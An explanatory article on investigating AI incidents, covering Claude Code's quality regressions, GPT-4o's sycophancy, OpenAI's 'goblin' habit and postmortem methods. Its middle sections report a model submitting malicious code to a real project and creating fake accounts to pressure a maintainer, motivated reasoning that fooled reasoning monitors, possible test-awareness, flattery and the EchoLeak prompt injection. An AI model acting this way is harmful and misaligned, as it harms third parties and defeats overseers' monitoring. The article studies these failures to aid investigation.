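Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the old change to see whether it would have found the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when the engineers supplied the other code repositories needed to understand the change, but Opus 4.6 did not.

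This result supports giving reviewers more context, and Anthropic is adding that ability to its tool. It is weak evidence of how many future bugs the tool will catch, because the test involved one known bug. Anthropic also does not report how many false warnings the same reviewer would raise on harmless changes. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty code, so an equivalent review may not have been possible at the time.

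In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's review, one user pointed out that better code review would not have prevented the other two problems, which were intentional choices. The code for a lower default can be flawless, so only a test of the product's quality, or better judgement of what users want, can show that the default is wrong.

### Removing the system prompt line by line

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The change passed several weeks of internal testing.

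During the investigation, the engineers ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. They used a wider range of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop in performance with the length limits. They removed the length instruction in the next release.

Ablation works well here because a system prompt consists of separate instructions that engineers can easily delete and restore. Everything else stays the same, so a reliable difference in the score must come from the missing line. Comparing dates cannot separate the causes when several changes go live together, as the length limits and Opus 4.7 did.

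The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Anthropic does not give the test's size or margin of error, and reliably detecting a 3% drop takes many trials. A team that tests dozens of lines on many evaluations should also expect some apparent drops by chance and repeat the test before blaming a line.

Testing one line at a time can miss problems caused by combinations of lines. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one of two harmful instructions seems to solve the problem if they do damage only together, but seems to have no effect if either does the damage by itself. A 20-line prompt requires 20 tests of single lines but 190 tests of pairs, so engineers usually have to choose which combinations to try.

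InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not the limits Anthropic described. They may be other instructions that the company never promised to remove, so the claim does not show that the rollback failed.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will also start to roll out changes gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

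### Criticism of the delay

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March 2026 but did not publish its review until April 23. Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) that some users said they felt "gaslit" by earlier statements that seemed to blame them. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the review but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, telling Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full and fixed. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

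In 2025, Anthropic had released information in stages. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates, announced on September 9 that engineers had resolved two faults. It did not mention the corrupted tokens, although Anthropic had rolled back the change that caused them a week earlier. The update also stated that the token-selection bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but in the full review eight days later, Anthropic said only that it might have. Early updates can confirm a problem to users, but the diagnosis may still change.

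One Hacker News user asked why the quality evaluations that Anthropic promised in September 2025 had not caught the problems of 2026. The April review contains no answer. A likely explanation is that the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, while the API worked normally. An evaluation that sent requests directly to the API would have missed these faults, however often it ran.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. All three product changes were meant to reduce how much text Claude had to process or write, so they would have saved computing power if they had worked as planned. That is compatible with Anthropic's stated reasons, such as shorter waits and lower usage for customers. The caching bug instead used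 more computing power because the servers had to reprocess text, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate saving.

Outside measurements do not show how much quality fell. Kennedy's team reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than the 3% that Anthropic measured for the length limits, but the two figures cover different faults and use different measures. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The difference is small, and the tests compared models rather than versions of Claude Code.

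### Complaints that the three changes may not explain

The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user who examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's summary, her main finding was that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first. She also estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's review.

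Cherny objected that the files might not support this estimate. A recent change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface, and the files stored on users' computers no longer contained it. An analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But Cherny also named a real change that could have had an effect. Since February 9, a feature called adaptive thinking had let the model decide how long to think on each turn.

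A later exchange gave some support to this second possibility. Cherny read five conversations that a dissatisfied user had submitted, all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the company investigated.

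One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had submitted the conversations still got poor results. Five conversations from one person cannot show how common the problem was, and harder questions might on their own lead to more reasoning or more errors. A better test would run the same tasks many times with adaptive thinking on and off. The April review lists no fault in adaptive thinking, so it does not establish whether the feature contributed to the complaints.

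## Finding out why a model behaved as it did

A model can misbehave because of what it learned during training, even when its serving software and harness work as intended. Behaviour such as flattering people or ignoring a boundary comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, so engineers cannot find the cause by reading the code. Instead, they examine what the training rewarded, or rerun the model many times with one thing changed.

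### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, published on May 2, gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
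|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's proposed explanation involves reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt and each one is scored. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each score combines several reward signals, which may measure whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

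The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.08 ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.04 ahead, so training begins to favour it.

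### What OpenAI showed and what it suspected

The published evidence supports only part of this explanation. OpenAI knew it had added the new signal, and it saw more balanced answers after returning to the earlier model. The update as a whole was therefore responsible, but the rollback can't show which changes mattered because it reversed them all at once.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish a measurement of how much the primary signal had weakened or a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Its evidence on memory was weaker still, since it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first explanation, OpenAI had stated more definitely that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

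A direct test, similar to the ablations of Claude Code's system prompt, would be to train the model again with one change left out and see whether the flattery disappears. But each test needs a new training run, which takes expensive computing power that the developer could use for the next model.

OpenAI often tests small changes to the training process separately before combining them. In the invented example, both changes would pass such a test, because neither causes flattery by itself.

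### The decision to launch

OpenAI also chose to release the update even though some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured it.

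OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results from the evaluations and A/B test. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good review of a service outage, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B test over the testers.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well on it.

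OpenAI can describe its own decision more confidently than it can describe the effect of a reward signal. But one bad launch is not enough to judge how reliable the testers' doubts are, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is qualitative, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

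### How a reward taught models to mention goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious habit to a reward signal, with considerably better evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but the habit grew from one model to the next. It was also easy to measure, because a program can count a word in millions of answers, whereas someone has to judge each answer for flattery.

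In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

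The investigators first looked at where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

This did not yet show that training was the cause, because the system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which might have been enough to produce some mentions of goblins. The investigators therefore took the model's outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Each comparison used the same task, so the difference could not come from some tasks being better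 suited to goblins.

OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared when the Nerdy personality was off. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to responses without the prompt. Reusing a model's outputs as examples for further training can strengthen such a habit, and a search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found the same problem with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

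Later events mostly fit this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which makes sense if it learned the habit from its training examples. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

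There is strong evidence that the reward encouraged goblins in the Nerdy personality, but weaker evidence that they spread from there, because some other part of training could have made them more common both inside and outside that personality. The most direct test would be to train a model without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI's account does not include one. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data in the same repair, so a drop in goblins in later models will not show which change caused it.

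### Replaying an incident with different information

Outside investigators usually cannot examine a model's training, but they can replay a situation with different information to test what affects the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did this after an incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

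In the test, a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%). Because the task was to carry out an attack, this rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

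The exercise itself may have contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that a configuration error in some challenges put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and turned to the outside project after they failed.

During that run, the model described real people as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The obvious explanation was that it had made a mistake about who they were. If so, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for UK AISI in five steps:

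1. Take the model's own summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, the harness regularly replaces the full history with such a summary to save space.
2. Replace misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. Add between 0 and 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
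4. Let the model resume the task from the edited summary, with another model inventing the responses of its tools so that nothing could reach the internet.
5. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

The researchers ran the fourth step 25 times for each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model. From about four clarifications on, Mythos 5 said in most runs that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate did not fall, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications.

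Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, or 12%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had a large effect, unlike the facts. They note that developers would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's message. The rate might differ there.

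These results are strong evidence that a simple mistake about the maintainer did not cause the behaviour, because correcting the mistake did not change it. They do not rule out that the same information would have helped earlier, because every replay started when the model already had a plan and was about to carry it out. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run in the total included an attempted attack.

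### The same behaviour with different causes

Anthropic used a similar method, which it calls resampling, on other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the assessment it published in September 2026, Anthropic found that models could take similar actions for different reasons.

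| Model | During the incident | In the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly said the internet was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | Clearer evidence made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
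| An internal research model | Stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real | It usually continued the attack |

A warning about authorisation would therefore help with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 mostly continued even with clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation. The internal model's case shows why one transcript is not enough. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have concluded that the model stops when it learns the truth, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that it may have stopped by luck.

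The two studies of Mythos 5 seem to differ on whether clear evidence can stop it. Anthropic found that unambiguous evidence did, while Järviniemi and colleagues saw no effect from 16 clarifications. The studies covered different incidents, and a statement in a summary may influence a model less than evidence it has just encountered.

### Why a model's own explanation may be wrong

A model's written reasoning is an obvious place to look for the cause of its behavior. In July 2026, Anthropic reported, based on Claude's written reasoning, that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company withdrew the claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed.

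One reason was a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the surrounding task. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident, so its error evidently did not come from an inability to interpret the evidence. Its answers to follow-up questions were also inconsistent. It was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

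Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked models whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and checked how often each appeared. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes also cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, even though it had found the project by searching for that theme.

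All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to complete the task. The pattern is suggestive, but they compiled the list from answers they had already seen, and another Claude model, Opus 5, did the classification.

The gap between what the models said and did also depended on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. For many attacks, the written reasoning contained no explanation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people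 or systems.

Misleading reasoning can also cause developers' monitoring tools to miss misbehaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the company's own exercises because they too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

### Looking for a cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

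Anthropic did have access, but could not identify a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly reward the behaviour. The result counts against the simplest version of UK AISI's hypothesis but does not rule the hypothesis out, because training could have preserved a tendency the model already had, or encouraged it only in rare situations that hardly affected the average rate.

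Anthropic's best evidence about training came from an experiment in which it added more exercises designed to teach good conduct. This reduced biased reasoning on a test that it had kept separate from training. The result shows that such exercises can help, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what caused the bias.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises similar to the one in the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

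| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
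| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The same rate can have different causes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical difficulties, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs contained a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. The possibility of being tested came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' runs. Both explanations could be partly right.

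The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. UK AISI used different scenarios and a different definition of harm, and measured rates of 1% or less for the two newer models. Neither figure can be used to predict how often these models would attack a real target.

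## What an incident review contains

Public examples of incident reviews include Anthropic's postmortems and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its July incident. The standard form for these reviews comes from Google's books on reliability engineering. This form also suits AI products, but investigators need additional records that ordinary software teams may not keep.

Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a review. Common triggers are data loss, visible degradation above a set threshold, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem before any alarm did. Under the last trigger, a fault found through users' complaints deserves a review even if it affected few requests.

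### The parts in order

Suppose a large online shop stops refunding sale items, but its AI support assistant still tells a few customers that they can return them for a full refund.

The review opens with a short summary that people outside the team can understand: for 11 days, the assistant promised refunds that the shop did not offer. The impact section then gives figures for the harm. Perhaps 50 of the 200,000 customers who asked about refunds received the false promise, and the shop spent £20,000 honouring it. Google recommends giving an informed estimate when exact data is missing, because a team must be able to measure a problem to tell whether it has fixed it. The shop would probably have to use a grader to estimate the 50, so the review should also give the grader's error rate.

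The timeline shows how long it took to detect the failure and contain it. Google's *Example Postmortem* is a completed form for an imaginary failure of a Shakespeare search engine. The outage begins at 14:54, an engineer receives alarms at 14:55, and the team has it under control at 15:36. Detection took one minute and containment another 41. The shop's timeline should start well before the first complaint and include every change to the refund policy, the model and the system prompt, because any of them could have caused the fault.

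Under detection, the team records who or what detected the problem, and why nobody noticed it sooner. The search engine returned error codes, which set off an alarm. The shop's servers recorded every false promise as a successful reply, so the first sign of the problem was a customer arguing with a member of staff.

The section on causes separates the trigger from the underlying weakness. The search engine had a bug that wasted a little of a limited resource, similar to memory, whenever someone searched for a word missing from its index of Shakespeare's works. Such searches were normally too rare for the bug to matter. The trigger was the discovery of a new sonnet containing one of these words, which led huge numbers of people to search for it. Adding the sonnet to the index stopped those searches from failing, but the bug remained until an engineer fixed it.

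The lessons section covers what went well, what slowed the response and where the team was lucky. In Google's example, the engineers were out of practice with this type of failure and miscalculated the extra capacity they needed by a factor of ten. They were lucky that a mailing list had the text of the new sonnet. The review records luck because the team may not have it next time. At the shop, the first three complaints could have gone to three different employees, and each might have treated the promise as a one-off.

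Finally, the review lists actions, each with a type, an owner and a tracking number. Google's example form has no column for due dates, but *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) suggests asking each owner to commit to a time frame. It also recommends wording an action so that everyone can tell when it is finished.

| Vague action | Better action | Purpose | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|
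| Improve refund answers | Remove replaced policy pages from the assistant's search index | Prevent | Head of search, July 4 |
| Monitor refunds | Compare every promised refund with the shop's rules and alert staff to mismatches | Detect | Head of support, July 18 |
| Respond faster | Add a switch that sends all refund questions to staff | Limit the damage | Head of engineering, July 11 |

Lunney and colleagues warn against alarms that would catch only a repeat of the last incident. An alarm for false promises about sale items would miss a false promise about delivery costs. At Google, a review of any incident that users could see must include at least one high-priority action.

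Senior engineers then check the draft review for completeness. Google's example of a good review went out within a week of the incident, while people still remembered the details, whereas its example of a bad review appeared four months after the incident.

### Why reviews do not blame people

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reviewers still record what people did. If an engineer approved a faulty change, they record the approval and explain why the change looked safe, without naming or criticising the engineer.

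The main reason not to blame individuals in an incident review is that, as in healthcare and aviation, people who fear punishment may keep quiet. In 2014, a Google engineer released a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service. The engineer reversed it at once, which limited the outage to four minutes, and later described the mistake at a company meeting, to applause. An engineer who expected punishment might have hesitated to reverse the change or talk about it.

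Blame also leads to weak repairs. The review that Google criticises proposes to "make humans less error-prone", but software is usually easier to change than human behaviour. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new employee, or a tired one at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake.

Even well-meaning investigators judge unfairly because they know how the story ended. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by a physician, argues that this knowledge makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), an essay by the engineer John Allspaw, recommends an interview method that reduces the problem:

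1. Let people describe the event before showing them any logs.
2. Repeat the account to them and correct it.
3. Identify the moments when events could have gone differently.
4. For each of these moments, ask what they saw, what they expected and which options they thought they had.

In an AI incident review, "the model hallucinated" is as unhelpful an explanation as "human error". Reviewers who accept either one stop investigating at the person or system that acted last, without finding out what to fix.

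### One root cause or several conditions

The main dispute about reviews is whether to look for a root cause. The best-known way to find one is the Five Whys, a technique from Toyota in which investigators ask why the failure happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. For the false refund promise, they might get this chain:

1. The assistant promised a refund because it read an old policy page.
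2. The page was still in the search index because nobody had removed it.
3. Nobody had removed it because the policy team did not know that the assistant used it.
4. The policy team did not know because its training did not cover the assistant.
5. The training did not cover the assistant because a manager had not updated it.

Better training is the obvious repair if reviewers follow this chain of answers, but the first question, why the assistant made the promise, has more than one true answer. The assistant also made the promise because its system prompt told it to settle complaints without involving staff, and starting from that answer leads to a different chain and a different repair. Allspaw objects that reviewers keep one answer at each step and discard the rest.

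The end of the causal chain is just as arbitrary. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT whom Allspaw quotes, lists several reasons investigators stop where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of cause or one they can fix, or they may have run out of information. They often stop at a person because it is hard to trace causes back through someone's decisions. They may also prefer a cause that does not embarrass the organisation.

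Cook argues that there is no single root cause to find, because an accident in a well-defended system requires several faults at once. Each is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. The conditions for a false promise might be these:

| Condition | Share of refund questions |
|---|---|
| The customer is asking about a sale item | 1 in 10 |
| The search tool returns both the new policy page and the old one | 1 in 20 |
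| The model relies on the old page despite the contradiction | 1 in 10 |
| The assistant answers without involving staff | 1 in 2 |

If the conditions are independent, all four coincide once in 4,000 questions:

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/4,000

Together, these conditions produce the 50 false promises among 200,000 questions. Each condition is fairly common and usually harmless, so testing any one of them alone would reveal little. If a routine update makes the search tool return both pages every time, the failure rate rises to one in 200, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

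Removing the old page would prevent this particular failure, but Cook argues that an identical accident was already unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing. A model that overlooks contradictions about refunds may also overlook them about warranties, and repairing only the search index would leave that weakness in place.

Some supporters of the Five Whys use it more broadly than its critics suggest. Google's example recommends it for understanding several contributing factors, and Lunney and colleagues recommend it but warn against ending the chain with a person. A team could write down every true answer at each step, which would produce a branching tree. This meets Allspaw's objection to a single chain, but the team still has to decide where each branch stops.

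One fault can also be clearly the most important to repair, as the caching bug in Claude Code was. The other conditions explain why reviewers, tests and staff all missed it. A review that listed only the bug would give the company no reason to change any of those checks.

### One incident analysed in both ways

Google now says its older habit of explaining outages as chains of failures was too limited, partly because the choice of a first event is subjective. It has adopted Leveson's STAMP framework, which treats an accident as a failure of control. In STAMP, a controller (a person, team or program) acts on a system based on its model of that system, and feedback keeps the model accurate. CAST is the framework's method for analysing past incidents. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the rewritten edition of Google's main reliability book, has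 a chapter on this kind of safety engineering.

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) applies both approaches to one Google Maps incident. Maps had begun to show "balance" after the names of some American cities, such as Indianapolis, because of a label in a census dataset. Specialists had checked the data for four states and found nothing wrong, but six other states contained misnamed cities.

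The root cause analysis attributed the failure to an evaluation tool that could not detect wrong names and a policy that did not specify which states to check. The proposed fixes included automatic checks for odd characters and a manual check of prominent cities. Checking prominent cities is better than choosing states at random, because four states picked at random from 50 would miss all six faulty ones about 59% of the time.

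Barroso used CAST to ask why each team's actions had made sense to that team. The import team trusted its policy because problems in earlier datasets had been spread evenly, so a small sample had been enough to find them. Engineers were slow to roll back the data because they did not know how large the problem was and because responsibility was divided between them and the import team. The two root causes explained how the bad data reached the public but not why it stayed public for so long.

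Barroso describes root cause analysis as purely technical, which is a little unfair to the original review, since it also proposed a new team to examine important datasets. But the example shows that a review can find true causes before publication and still miss the reasons for a slow response.

A second Google incident shows why it matters how long a system has been in danger. In 2021, a program that trims unused computing allowances received wrong figures for an important service and scheduled a cut to that service's allowance. The program waited several weeks so that someone could object, but no one received a notice, and the cut eventually caused a major outage. Engineers could have prevented the outage at any time during those weeks. The shop was in similar danger from the day it changed its policy and left the old page in the index.

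Google says such analyses take engineers weeks and that their forward-looking version has found hundreds of possible failures before they happened. It does not report whether teams using CAST have fewer repeated incidents than teams using the Five Whys.

### Sorting the causes of an AI agent's failure

An AI agent's failure can begin in its training, in the material it reads or in the way it handles a task. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort these causes into three classes:

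- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, feedback from raters, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken or overly powerful tool, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, chose what to do or carried it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

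In the refund case, the instruction to avoid involving staff is a system factor, and the old policy page is a contextual one. The cognitive error could have occurred at any of the four stages. The assistant may have overlooked the new page, misread it, or understood it but decided to please the customer anyway. Or it may have chosen the right answer but filled in the wrong reply template.

The classes overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise using the one that best helps identify a repair. They compiled the framework from existing methods and examples, and did not test whether investigators who use it find more causes.

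EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the limits of reviewing an incident from public information. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make this office assistant reveal confidential data. Public information did not show whether Copilot had misclassified the instructions as a trusted request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. This matters for the repair because clearer labelling of untrusted text might help in the first case but not in the second.

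### The records investigators need

To choose between such explanations, investigators need to know what each part of the system received and produced. Ezell and colleagues group the necessary records into activity logs, system documentation and tool information. The table applies these categories to the refund case.

| Record | What the shop could learn |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether an instruction encouraged the promise |
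| Customer's messages | Whether the customer mentioned the sale |
| Pages returned by the search tool | Whether the assistant received the new policy |
| Harness logs | Whether the software cut off part of a page |
| Reasoning trace | Whether the model mentioned the contradiction |
| Change logs | What had changed shortly before the first promise |
| Model version, settings and random seed | How to recreate the conversation |
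| Tool permissions, errors and state | Whether the assistant could issue a refund itself, and whether it did |

A reviewer could answer almost none of these questions from the final reply alone. The reviewer needs to read the reasoning trace with particular caution, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what drove its behaviour, as the investigations of Claude Mythos 5 found.

These records also contain private information, so companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A shop with a 30-day limit would have no log of the conversation if the customer first asked for the promised money after six weeks. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer during an investigation or for risky uses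 such as financial decisions. They also suggest giving outside investigators redacted logs at first and fuller access in serious cases.

Public incident databases rarely contain such records because they depend on news stories and voluntary reports. They are useful for spotting broad trends but can seldom show why a particular agent failed.

### When the system changes before the review is done

AI systems may change while people are still investigating them, according to the description of *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk by the resilience engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda. Developers update models, rewrite prompts and give agents new tools, so the findings may describe a system that no longer exists by the time a team acts on them.

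Suppose the shop switches to a newer model during its investigation, and the false promise no longer appears. The new model may be better at detecting contradictions, or the engineers may have been lucky. If the model relies on the old page one time in ten, ten reruns will all look fine about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The shop needs many reruns on both the old system and the new one.

A review can confirm the cause of a failure only if someone saved the old configuration, including the policy pages as they stood on the day of the failure. A shop that rents its model from another company also depends on that company to keep the old version available. If the old version is gone, the review should call the cause probable, and the team should check that each planned repair still makes sense for the current system.

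### What the law requires companies to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. Before telling the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Act's original timetable applied these rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

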